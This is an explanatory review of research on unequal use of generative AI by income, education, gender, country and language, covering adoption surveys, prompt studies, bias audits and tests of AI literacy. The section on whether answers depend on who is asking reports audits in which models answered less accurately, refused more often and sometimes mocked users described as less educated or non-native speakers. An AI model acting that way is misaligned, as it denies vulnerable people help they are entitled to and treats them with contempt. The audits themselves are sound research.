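In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same nationally representative panel of 12,224 American residents twice over a year, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences between samples for real change. Language model use was more common among people with college education and higher incomes, men, younger adults, and people in analytical occupations such as science and engineering. It was also more common among people who scored above the median on cognitive ability, internet literacy and openness to new experience. The gaps did not appear to be shrinking, and many seemed to be growing.

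Browsing records, which don't rely on people's memory, show a similar trend. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, a 2026 study of home internet browsing, the difference in adoption between high- and low-income households was "if anything increasing over time". The study's partial explanation is that households were more likely to adopt AI if they already used the internet for activities a chatbot can help with. A family that compares mortgages online, for example, has more use for a chatbot than one that mostly streams films.

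Neither result shows that the less advantaged groups will stay behind. About half of adults in the United States use chatbots, which puts the country near the middle of the adoption S-curve. The gap between groups in percentage points tends to be widest at that stage, even if one group adopts only slightly later than the other.

Pew Research Center's surveys allow a rough estimate of how far lower-income adults lag behind upper-income adults in using chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. The shares in 2026 were 41% of lower-income adults (less than about $51,900 a year for a family of three), 49% of middle-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults (more than about $155,600). The estimate assumes that the income groups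 follow the same logistic curve at different times, and that the rise from 33% to 49% in eighteen months gives its speed. The odds of use (users divided by non-users) then grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year. The odds are 1.94 for upper-income adults and 0.69 for lower-income adults, a ratio of 2.8. At that speed, lower-income adults would take about 2.3 years to reach upper-income adults' current level of use.

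That delay is far shorter than the fifteen years or more that some groups of Americans lagged in using the internet. The estimate may even be too long, because Pew changed its question. Until 2026 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which counted anyone who had tried one once. It now asks "do you ever use" one. This stricter wording probably leads the surveys to understate growth since 2024, and faster growth would mean a shorter delay. The estimate also assumes that lower-income adults will eventually reach the same level of use as everyone else, which survey data can't yet confirm.

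The gender gap in overall chatbot use has closed in Pew's figures. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used them, which Pew treats as about the same. Men were still more likely to use them every day (27% to 20%). Income and education gaps could change in the same way, with nearly everyone using chatbots a little and better-off people using them much more.

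Parents may pass these differences on to their children. In *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, Diliberti (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 young people aged 12 to 18 for RAND, a research organisation. Higher-income parents used AI more and gave their teenagers more encouragement to use it. Diliberti warns that this could contribute to an income gap in the use of AI for schoolwork. Whether that gap would hurt poorer teenagers depends on whether AI helps pupils learn, which a survey of use cannot establish.

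### Experience with older technology

Angrisani's team found that generative AI users had higher internet literacy, which is one form of experience. In their Italian survey, Savoldi and colleagues measured another form by counting how many of five older language tools, such as machine translation, each person had used. They then estimated how this count related to chatbot use, after adjusting for age, gender, region, education and socioeconomic status.

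Savoldi and colleagues call prior experience the strongest positive predictor of chatbot use. Each additional tool a person had used multiplied the odds of using a chatbot by 1.86. For someone with an even chance of being a user, one more tool would raise that chance to 65%. Having a degree multiplied the odds by 1.63, and higher status by 1.71. The ranking depends partly on the scale, since a person can have used up to five tools but either has a degree or doesn't. Still, two extra tools multiply the odds by about 3.5, far more than a degree does.

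Experience with translation software and voice assistants explained little of the education gap in chatbot use in this sample. A degree multiplied the odds of use by 1.72 before the model accounted for that experience, and by 1.63 afterwards. It's also unclear whether experience with those tools makes people adopt chatbots, because someone who is curious about technology, or whose job involves a lot of writing in foreign languages, will try all of them.

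The volunteer sample limits how well these numbers generalize, because 69% of the volunteers were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italian adults. Savoldi and colleagues argue that their estimates are conservative, because any divide among such educated people is probably wider in the whole population. That seems likely for people with little schooling, who would rarely come across an online survey about AI unless they were already interested in it.

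### Why people do not use chatbots

Pew asked the adults who did not use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for six in ten, worries about their personal information for 54% and distrust of the answers' accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use one was a major reason for only 29%, though it was a minor reason for another 26%. Fear of other people's judgement was a major reason for 3%. Two thirds thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

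Most non-users say they don't want to use chatbots, which could limit how much teaching people to use them would narrow the gap. But lack of interest is hard to separate from lack of knowledge. A person who thinks chatbots are for writing poems and school essays may reasonably have no interest in them, and may never learn that they can also explain a letter from the tax office. In the same survey, 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

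In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 workers in occupations that AI could affect. According to Ford and Ford, telling workers what AI could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they adopted it. Non-users mostly cited the training they would need and restrictions by their employers, which better information wouldn't remove.

Savoldi and colleagues divided their 373 Italian non-users into two groups. About 40% either did not know chatbots existed or could not use them. The other 60% chose not to use them, from preference or because they saw no use for them. When asked what might change their minds, 70% of the first group wanted help with understanding and using chatbots. In the second group, 32% said they had no interest in ever using one, compared with 13% of the first. A course could plausibly help the first group. For the second, Savoldi's team suggests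 that the problem may be the tools, because companies improve them for the writing and coding that current users want and give less attention to needs such as organising care or household tasks.

In the Census survey, 2,062 non-users answered yes or no when asked whether they had actively opted out of AI, and 32.4% of them said yes. Ford and Ford left out those who were not sure, and counting them would lower the share to about a quarter of all non-users. The phrase "opted out" is also vague. Some respondents may have meant a considered decision, and others that they had switched off an AI feature on their phone.

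Opting out had almost no relation to income or education. Women who did not use AI were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, and remote workers were about 10 points more likely than others. Ford and Ford suggest that the difference for remote workers may reflect resistance among people who feel that AI threatens their jobs, but the Bureau did not ask people why they opted out.

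The share of non-users who have opted out shows no pattern by education. If it is about a third at every level, then refusers make up about 19% of people without college and 7% of people with graduate degrees. That 12-point difference is about a third of the 38-point gap in AI use between the two groups. Most of the gap would therefore come from people who have never made a decision about AI, whom an invitation, a demonstration or a change of job could most easily reach.

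### Use without skill, and skill without confidence

Adoption surveys don't distinguish people who check a chatbot's answers from people who accept every answer unchecked. In Pew's survey, 37% of chatbot users were very or extremely confident about using chatbots, and 16% were not too confident or not at all confident. Confidence can come from ability or from never having noticed a mistake. In the Italian survey, 39.5% of users said they had come across errors or bias in a chatbot's answers, and another 24.3% weren't sure. The remaining third had presumably encountered some errors without recognising them.

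Practice probably helps. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026). If so, people who adopt AI two years later also get less practice. Some of the 10% difference may instead arise because people who get poor results have less reason to keep using a chatbot.

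### Who pays for stronger models

Most people who use generative AI use free versions, so most of the differences described so far are between people who use a free chatbot and people who use none. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports PNC Bank's finding, from its card data, that about 2% of American households pay for a generative AI subscription, mostly at $20 a month. That was up about 155% on the year before. Bank of America Institute put the figure at about 3% of the bank's own customers in March 2026. By comparison, about a quarter of households in PNC's data pay for streaming.

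A divide between free and paid models could therefore grow quickly, but it has involved few households so far. The average subscription in PNC's data lasts seven months, which means many subscribers soon stop paying. Card data also miss accounts that employers pay for. Graduates are more likely to use AI at work, so they may also be more likely to get a stronger model, or an agent that carries out tasks by itself, without spending their own money.

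Some indirect evidence about income comes from a survey by Epoch AI, a research group, which asked about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. According to figures quoted in beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income*, 80% of Claude users had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with about 50% of all adults and 37% of people who used Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook and WhatsApp. For the other large services, the share was between 56% and 64%.

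People with different incomes therefore tend to use different products, at least at the extremes. The Claude figure comes from a small group, since only 6% of adults in Pew's February survey used Claude. It also doesn't show that richer people pay for better AI, because Claude has a free version and many people start using it through software jobs, which pay well. To find out whether paying gets people better help, researchers would need to know which model each person used and whether they had paid for it.

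## Records of what people ask AI and what they get back

Survey answers depend on what people remember and choose to report. Records of real use avoid that problem, but they usually lack the facts needed to study inequality. A chatbot company knows what its users typed and roughly where they were, but rarely knows their education or income. Some researchers therefore ask people to share their prompts along with facts about themselves. Others study households that let a company track their browsing, so they know the households' income but not what they typed to the chatbot.

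### Prompts from people of known status

For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) collected 6,482 prompts directly from users. They recruited 1,000 native English speakers, mostly in the United States and Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants pasted in up to ten of their latest requests to a chatbot. They also placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from worst off to best off. The team counted steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. Too many people in the first round chose the middle, so the team recruited a second round of 380 only from the two ends.

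Upper-class participants used chatbots more often than lower-class ones. Middle- and upper-class participants were more likely to use them for work and education, and for tasks such as editing, summarizing, coding and analysing data. Lower-class participants leaned more towards entertainment, brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. These comparisons do not adjust for occupation, which could explain part of the difference. Equipment may also matter, because coding is hard on a phone and access to a laptop rose with status, while daily access to a smartphone was about the same in all three classes.

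The prompts themselves also differed, though not by much.

| Feature of the prompts | Lower | Middle | Upper | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Yes, lower against upper |
| Concreteness of the words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Yes, upper against the others |
| Prompts with a greeting, "please" or thanks | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% | No |
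| Prompts with technical jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% | No |

The abstract of *The AI Gap* lists greetings and thanks among the class differences, but the analysis found no significant difference in either. The gap in concreteness is significant but tiny, at 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Bassignana and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess a writer's social class from the words in a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that gives each class equal weight, while random guessing in proportion to class size would score about 33. The wording of a single prompt is therefore very weak evidence of its writer's class.

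Subject matter differed more visibly. All three classes asked about money, jobs and food, but their questions reflected different circumstances. One lower-class participant asked, "What is the best way to reduce my debt", and one upper-class participant asked, "how long should I invest for?" These questions reflect different problems rather than different levels of skill, so a course in prompting would not remove the difference.

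The sample was made up of people who do online tasks for pay, and they are probably more comfortable with technology than most. Some may have invented prompts, since the team paid a bonus for each extra one. The ladder measures how people see themselves, and many compare themselves with their neighbours and choose the middle.

### Whether shorter prompts are better prompts

Upper-class users write shorter and more abstract prompts, but that doesn't show that their prompts are better. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that a wider vocabulary lets these users say the same thing in fewer words, but they found no significant difference between the classes on their measures of vocabulary. A few people who pasted in long documents could also have raised the average prompt length for lower-class users.

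The question about investing is shorter than the one about debt, but a chatbot cannot answer it well without knowing what the money is for. One of the most precise published prompts came from an upper-class participant who wanted a water filter, and it is long because it names the pollutants the filter should remove. The team collected prompts without the replies, so the data cannot show who got better help. The data also don't show whether someone who began with a vague question later clarified it.

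A later experiment on the models themselves, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), suggests that detail helps. The researchers took real requests in Chinese for help with writing tasks and had a language model translate each into several English versions. The versions varied in the quality of their content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each on a four-level scale. Then 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered the same 5,000 prompts, and another model rated the answers on a five-point scale.

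Each one-level increase in content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered most, and the top level for content required "specific, relevant details". Using a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. If each step up the scale is worth the same, going from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential feature would add about 0.42 points, twice as much as the larger model.

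Part of the effect of content may come from the scoring. The model that rated the answers was given a full translation of the original request, so it could mark down an answer for missing details that the prompt had left out. But real users who leave out details also get answers that don't account for them. The model's ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55).

These findings don't prove that lower-class users write better prompts, because their extra words may not add useful detail. But *Lost in Translation* doesn't support the idea that brevity is a skill, and teaching people to keep prompts short could make their results worse.

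### ChatGPT at home

Browsing records cover a much larger group of people. *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, by the economists Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, uses data from Comscore, a company that tracks web use on the computers of consenting households. The data cover more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024 and include each household's income and the age of its head, but not education. They leave out phones, so they understate how many households used ChatGPT.

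| Group | Had used ChatGPT by late 2023 | By late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young head of household | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged head | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Older head | 6.3% | 10.6% |

The gap in generative AI use between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, but the ratio of their usage rates fell from 1.7 to 1.5, as it would if poorer households were following the same S-shaped adoption curve a little later. The age difference looks more persistent, since households with young heads stayed about 2.3 times as likely to have used generative AI as those with older heads.

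The economists inferred what people used ChatGPT for from the websites those people visited just before and after. They used it mostly for chores and study. *The GenAI Divide* (Waikar, 2026), a summary for Stanford's business school, gives the examples of tax websites during tax season and the online platforms where students find their coursework.

The economists then estimated how ChatGPT changed the way households spent their time online. They measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021 went to sites whose functions ChatGPT could later take over, such as study aids. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and the economists compared them with others of similar income, age and location. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because someone who has just lost a job might start using ChatGPT and also spend more time on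 job sites.

According to Waikar, adopting ChatGPT raised the share of browsing time spent on leisure by 31 percentage points and cut the share spent on productive sites by 21. Total time on productive tasks did not change, while leisure browsing grew. The economists interpret this as people getting more chores done in the same time, and calculate that ChatGPT made these tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

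That range depends heavily on a theoretical model of how households divide their time, because nobody observed how many chores got done. The underlying estimate for leisure is also surprisingly large. Households one unit higher on the 2021 measure, on a logarithmic scale, were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT and had about 3% more growth in leisure browsing. If ChatGPT caused all of that growth, adopters must have increased their leisure browsing about four and a half times. Even a small effect from some other cause would make the estimate far too high. And since productive time on home computers did not fall, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, such as phone use, television or sleep.

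ChatGPT probably saves some households time on chores. The size of the saving is much less certain, and Waikar's "up to an estimated 176%" is the top of the range. The estimates describe an average adopter, so the main evidence that richer households gain more is that more of them adopted ChatGPT.

### Differences between countries

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Madeleine Daepp and Isaac Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, and kept only people with at least five conversations. A language model sorted the conversations by purpose, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about as well as the reviewers' labels matched each other.

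In two thirds of countries, most users used the chatbot mainly for schooling, which included anything that looked like an assignment. Schooling use was more common in poorer countries, with a correlation of −0.64 between a country's rank on schooling use and its rank on income per person. Use for paid work was also more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure use was more common in richer ones (0.69).

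This reverses the usage gap that researchers had found within countries for the internet. Daepp and Slaughter offer several explanations. Students may be the first to adopt chatbots, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. Professionals in rich countries may have moved to paid chatbots, leaving more leisure users on the free one. Or people in poorer countries may need more help with learning. The first two explanations would make the pattern temporary or specific to Bing Copilot. Even if the third is right, that would not mean pupils learned more, since asking a chatbot to explain a problem and asking it to do the homework both count as schooling.

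Companies' reports have a similar limitation, because each describes only its own users. Studies that Daepp and Slaughter cite found that people used ChatGPT a lot for writing, Anthropic's Claude for programming and Microsoft's Copilot for office work. Someone who looked only at Claude's records would greatly overestimate how much people in general use AI to write software.

Microsoft estimates use of any generative AI product by adjusting data from its own products for each country's devices, internet access and population. Microsoft (2026) put use in the first half of 2025 at 22.9% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 13.1% in the Global South. By the first quarter of 2026, the figures were 27.5% and 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 points and the ratio rose slightly, from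 1.75 to 1.79, so the South was not catching up on either measure. Use also varies widely within these groups. IT-Online reports that South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, above the world figure of 17.8%.

### Why people chat in English

In Africa and Asia, the share of Bing Copilot users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. Daepp and Slaughter link this to how well models handle different languages. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, 15 models averaged 64.6% in European and American languages, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in African ones. People rarely used a language other than English unless models scored at least about 65% in it, and they almost never used African languages.

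Poor performance is a plausible reason for choosing English, but the pattern could also reflect who adopted first. Early users in Lagos or Dhaka were probably better educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English already. In that case, people who don't use AI because of a language barrier would be missing from the records. Daepp and Slaughter also cite a study by Misra and colleagues that suggests language affects adoption. In countries where most people speak a language with little text online, adoption was 20% lower than income, demographics and internet access would predict.

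A course in prompting would do little for someone whose language the chatbot handles badly, but better models may already be reducing this problem. South Korea, Thailand and Japan had the largest changes in adoption in early 2026, and Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports that models' improved abilities in Asian languages partly drove growth in the region.

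### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

Two people who ask the same question may get different answers if the chatbot has or infers information about them. Researchers test for this with audits, in which they repeat a question and change only the information about the user.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They placed a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country.

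On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user's biography described little schooling or non-native English than when there was no biography. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The team read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. In one, Claude wrote that the question seemed to be outside the experience of life in a small village, though it answered the same question correctly for other users.

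A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies exaggerated the traits. Few people introduce themselves before asking about science, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations can build up a similar profile. All three models had come out by mid-2024 and much better ones have replaced them, though MIT News reported the results in February 2026 as a finding about "leading AI models".

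Later audits examine related questions rather than repeating this test. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini the same neurological symptoms but changed the patient's insurance, job and housing. All three models recommended the emergency room more often for poorer patients, by 13 to 50 percentage points, while their stated medical reasoning stayed nearly the same. When a ZIP code was the sole socioeconomic clue, only Gemini's recommendations changed.

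Wong calls this shift protective because the models were more cautious with poorer patients. An uninsured patient without an emergency would still face a large bill. The result covers only one set of symptoms, but it shows that recent models respond to status when a user states it.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, separate statements about status from two other kinds of clue, names and writing style, and argue that mixing these up is one reason audits disagree. When they tested three models with Chilean names, which can suggest both ethnicity and class, the wording, tone and content of answers varied, most consistently in questions about employment. They also point out that a difference need not be unfair. For example, a user's job can be relevant to good career advice.

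Education made less difference when models had only a person's earlier conversations to work from. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) gave versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma such histories, then asked them about topics such as salaries, benefits, law and medicine. Answers often varied between groups, particularly by region, religion and ethnicity, but on average they varied least by education and political leaning. The effect of an explicit biography may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

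Writing style is harder to keep out of a conversation. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models gave somewhat worse answers to prompts with weaker spelling and punctuation, though they did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes. When prompts had poorer vocabulary and organization, the replies had the same weaknesses. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is limited could therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent writer would. However, the prompts were artificial, and the experiment stopped after one reply, so it does not show how much of the difference would remain if the user asked for a better draft.

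## Tests of AI literacy and who scores well on them

Records of conversations seldom show whether someone noticed a wrong answer or could have got a better one. To find out, researchers have to ask people about their ability or test it.

### Three ways to measure AI literacy

The cheapest way to test AI literacy is to ask people to rate themselves. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked teachers in Taiwan how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". The answers partly reflect confidence, and people may be confident because they have never noticed a chatbot's mistakes. Still, 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a 2024 review relied on self-rating, as Verí (2026) notes in *Beyond AI Literacy*.

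Knowledge questions have right and wrong answers. One question in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) lists four statements about generative AI and asks which is false. The intended answer is that AI deeply understands the content it generates. A person can learn that answer without being able to write a useful prompt. Such questions also go out of date. The older test that Bogart's team started from assumed that people are better than AI at proving theorems and understanding irony, so a well-informed person could now lose marks.

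The third method is to have people perform a task. Bogart's team had US Navy trainees take pictures with a robot's camera, label them, and use them to train an object recognition model. The team also wrote scenario questions, which are quicker to mark. In one, an AI model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, but many of the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognize that inconsistent labels may make it harder to train the model. Tasks come closest to real work, but they are expensive to run, and a score on one job may be a poor guide to performance on another. A nurse who fails the landing gear question could still be good at spotting a chatbot's mistakes about medicines.

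### Who recognizes AI in everyday products

*Socioeconomic Disparities in AI Awareness* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2026), the largest study of AI knowledge by education and income, analysed a Pew survey of 10,087 American adults that included six multiple-choice questions about where everyday products use AI. People with more education or income recognized AI more often, felt more familiar with it and used it more. Education was more closely related to use than income was. Pew Research Center (2023) reported that respondents got an average of 3.7 questions right. It found that 30% of all adults got all six right, compared with 53% of those with a postgraduate degree.

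Feeling familiar with AI predicted awareness better than using AI did. Wang thinks this is because companies build AI into apps without making it obvious. Someone can follow Spotify's recommendations every day and never learn that AI produces them.

Ford and Ford call the findings of Wang and colleagues questionable because the study used linear regression, which treats ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers, so moving up one income bracket always counts the same. The question about use also had no option for people who never use AI, as the lowest was "less often". Ford and Ford accept that the direction of the results may still be right. Their criticism matters most for the comparisons involving use and income. The large education gap in awareness appears in Pew's percentages, which don't depend on the regression.

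The age of the data is a bigger problem. Pew ran the survey in 2022, when 26% of American adults had heard a lot about AI. By February 2026 the figure was 48%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Pew's quiz also tested whether people could recognize AI inside other products, which is a different skill from using a chatbot. Someone who failed it in 2022 may now use a chatbot every day.

Other surveys also find that more educated people know more about AI. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 965 American adults, found that education and seeing information about AI on social media both predicted greater knowledge. The gap between social groups was about the same however much of this information people saw, although the knowledge gap hypothesis might have led one to expect a wider gap among those who saw more.

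### Whether people know how good they are

Self-ratings of AI literacy have almost no relation to test scores. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, developed a 51-question test and gave it to 514 German-speaking adults. Their scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test, but at only 0.04 with their self-ratings. Verí combined this result with two others and got an average correlation of 0.055, so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so a different questionnaire might predict test scores better. In Taiwan, Zhang's team compared several parts of a self-rating with several parts of a test and found correlations from 0.07 to 0.24.

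A low correlation does not mean that most people overrate themselves. Zhang and colleagues sorted their 288 teachers into groups with similar patterns of answers. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average. The other groups' ratings and scores matched more closely. (These comparisons are with other teachers in the sample, so they show who ranked themselves too high, not who expected more right answers than they got.)

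Teachers with prior training in AI did not always rate themselves accurately. Of the 186 who had some training, 75 belonged to a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. Among the 102 teachers with no training, the clearest pattern was a low self-rating and a low score, which 30 of them had. An introductory course might raise confidence faster than knowledge, or confident people may be more likely to sign up for one.

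Using AI can also make it harder for people to judge their own work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

There is little evidence on whether more educated people overrate their AI skills. The closest evidence comes from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, found that among Canadians with equal measured skill, men and people with at least a bachelor's degree were more likely to overrate how well they had done. If the same is true of AI, surveys that rely on self-rating would exaggerate the education gap in skill and make women look less skilled than they are.

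### Why people who know less can be keener on AI

In most of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI tended to want to use it more, the opposite of what most people expect. Five of the studies compared people's scores on a test of 17 or 25 questions with one measure of how open they were to AI. The last column converts the results into the difference in openness associated with scoring one standard deviation lower.

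| Participants | What the researchers measured | Difference for lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments, 1 to 5 | +0.2 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, 1 to 5 | +0.2 |
| 1,006 adults, representative of the US on age, gender, ethnicity and region | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks, 1 to 7 | +0.5 |
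| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products, 1 to 7 | +0.1 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | +0.2 |

The differences are consistent but mostly small. Another study compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise were less open to AI products. It measured expertise by things like job titles and coding activity, so the measure reflects how many specialists a country has more than what ordinary people know.

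Tully and colleagues argue that lower scorers are more open to AI because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may be amazed that it can write a love poem, whereas someone who does know sees a program reproducing patterns in text. Lower scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this partly accounted for their greater openness. In the seventh study, lower scorers had a stronger preference for AI than higher scorers did on tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but higher scorers had the stronger preference on tasks that don't.

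Careless answering could explain part of this. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on the test and tend to score near the middle of the other scales. In the study of past use, the average answer was only about 1.8 out of 5, so random clicking would look like unusually heavy use. Carelessness could also produce the reversal if most people prefer a human for the first kind of task and AI for the second. But carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers screened out many inattentive people, and the link with past use held after they controlled for scores on a general knowledge quiz, which careless people would also have failed.

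These results seem to conflict with the Census figures, in which household AI use rose steeply with education. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, based on responses from nearly 4,800 people, also found that people with more education and income knew more about AI, used it more and trusted it more.

Education may increase AI use by leading to office jobs, while knowing more about AI makes people with similar jobs slightly less enthusiastic about it. Being open to AI is different from having a reason to use it. The students in Tully's study saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing and read that the tool would be free. A cleaner who has barely heard of chatbots might be delighted by the same demonstration, but has no reports to write at work and may never be shown it. AI test scores also don't measure social position, and among the 401 online workers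 they were unrelated to income.

That explanation is only a possibility, because no study here separates the two effects. The results from the 401 online workers fit it least well, because lower scorers reported more actual use. But these workers were already doing paid tasks online, so they had far more opportunity to use AI than most people with little schooling.

### Over-reliance and fraud

In *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for the American Marketing Association, Tully and colleagues suggest that stressing AI's magic can encourage adoption but may lead people to overestimate what it can do. However, lower scorers in their fourth test-based study rated AI as less capable than higher scorers did and feared it more, so they do not seem to trust it blindly. The studies also measured willingness to use AI, not whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, so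 they do not show whether people who know little about AI and find it magical accept answers they should check.

Tully and colleagues advise companies to consider aiming AI products at people with lower AI literacy, and warn that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal. A company that followed this advice would have little reason to teach its customers about AI. A good AI literacy course could reduce AI's appeal in the same way and leave people using it less, so adoption is a poor measure of whether the course worked.

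Wang and colleagues argue that people who are less aware of AI are easier to deceive or manipulate, for instance with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). This is plausible, since someone who doesn't know that software can imitate a relative's voice has little reason to doubt a phone call asking for money. But they have no data on whether anyone fell for a fraud, and knowing that deepfakes exist may not be enough to spot one.

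### What tests of students can add

*Beyond the Digital Divide*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, surveyed more than 700 undergraduates at a large public university in the United States. Black and Hispanic students reported lower conceptual literacy about generative AI than white students, while Asian and Pacific Islander students had higher technical literacy. Women had started using generative AI later than men and were less confident in their ability, though they were about as motivated. International and multilingual students used it more.

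All these students had reached university, so their level of education can't explain the differences, though the quality of their earlier schools may. Women's lower confidence is also weak evidence of lower skill, because the two are only loosely related.

A much larger test is due in 2029, when the OECD's PISA survey of 15-year-olds will include an assessment of media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run that round, expects it to cover more than 90 countries and economies. Pupils will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*.

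*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the assessment will cover, including finding, using, evaluating and creating media, working with other people and acting ethically. In the example task, a pupil gets instructions in a chat tool, reads a news page in a simulated browser, then chooses search terms and compares other pages. This task would record what pupils do as well as what they know.

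Such a task also depends heavily on reading, so a pupil who reads slowly may do badly without having particular trouble with AI. The OECD has made reading the main subject of the 2029 round, so researchers should be able to compare pupils who read equally well but come from different backgrounds. The results will probably not come out until 2030, and they won't cover adults who left school early, a group that few existing tests have included.

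### How far scores predict useful work

The best evidence that a knowledge test predicts how well people work with AI comes from GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI literacy. Verí describes a study by Jin and colleagues in which 83 people took the test, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and did tasks with AI help. Test scores predicted performance on the tasks better than self-ratings did. Self-ratings had no clear relation to performance once the researchers accounted for test scores and initial performance.

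Bogart's team found that the type of question may matter. They compared how well a revised knowledge test and the scenario questions predicted trainees' results on other tasks in a competition. Scenario scores correlated more strongly than knowledge scores with written explanations of the trainees' choices (0.70 against 0.24) and with how well their object-recognition models worked (0.61 against 0.43). The knowledge test did slightly better on a third task, collecting and organizing a set of images (0.51 against 0.39). But the comparison covered just ten people. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only one of the six does.

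Asking people about their habits may be more useful than asking about their ability. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire about whether people verify AI answers, want to understand them and reflect on how they use AI. Verí reports that people with higher scores checked claims more often and in more ways, and were more accurate in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. The questionnaire still relies on self-report, but people can probably remember whether they check sources more easily than they can judge their own skill.

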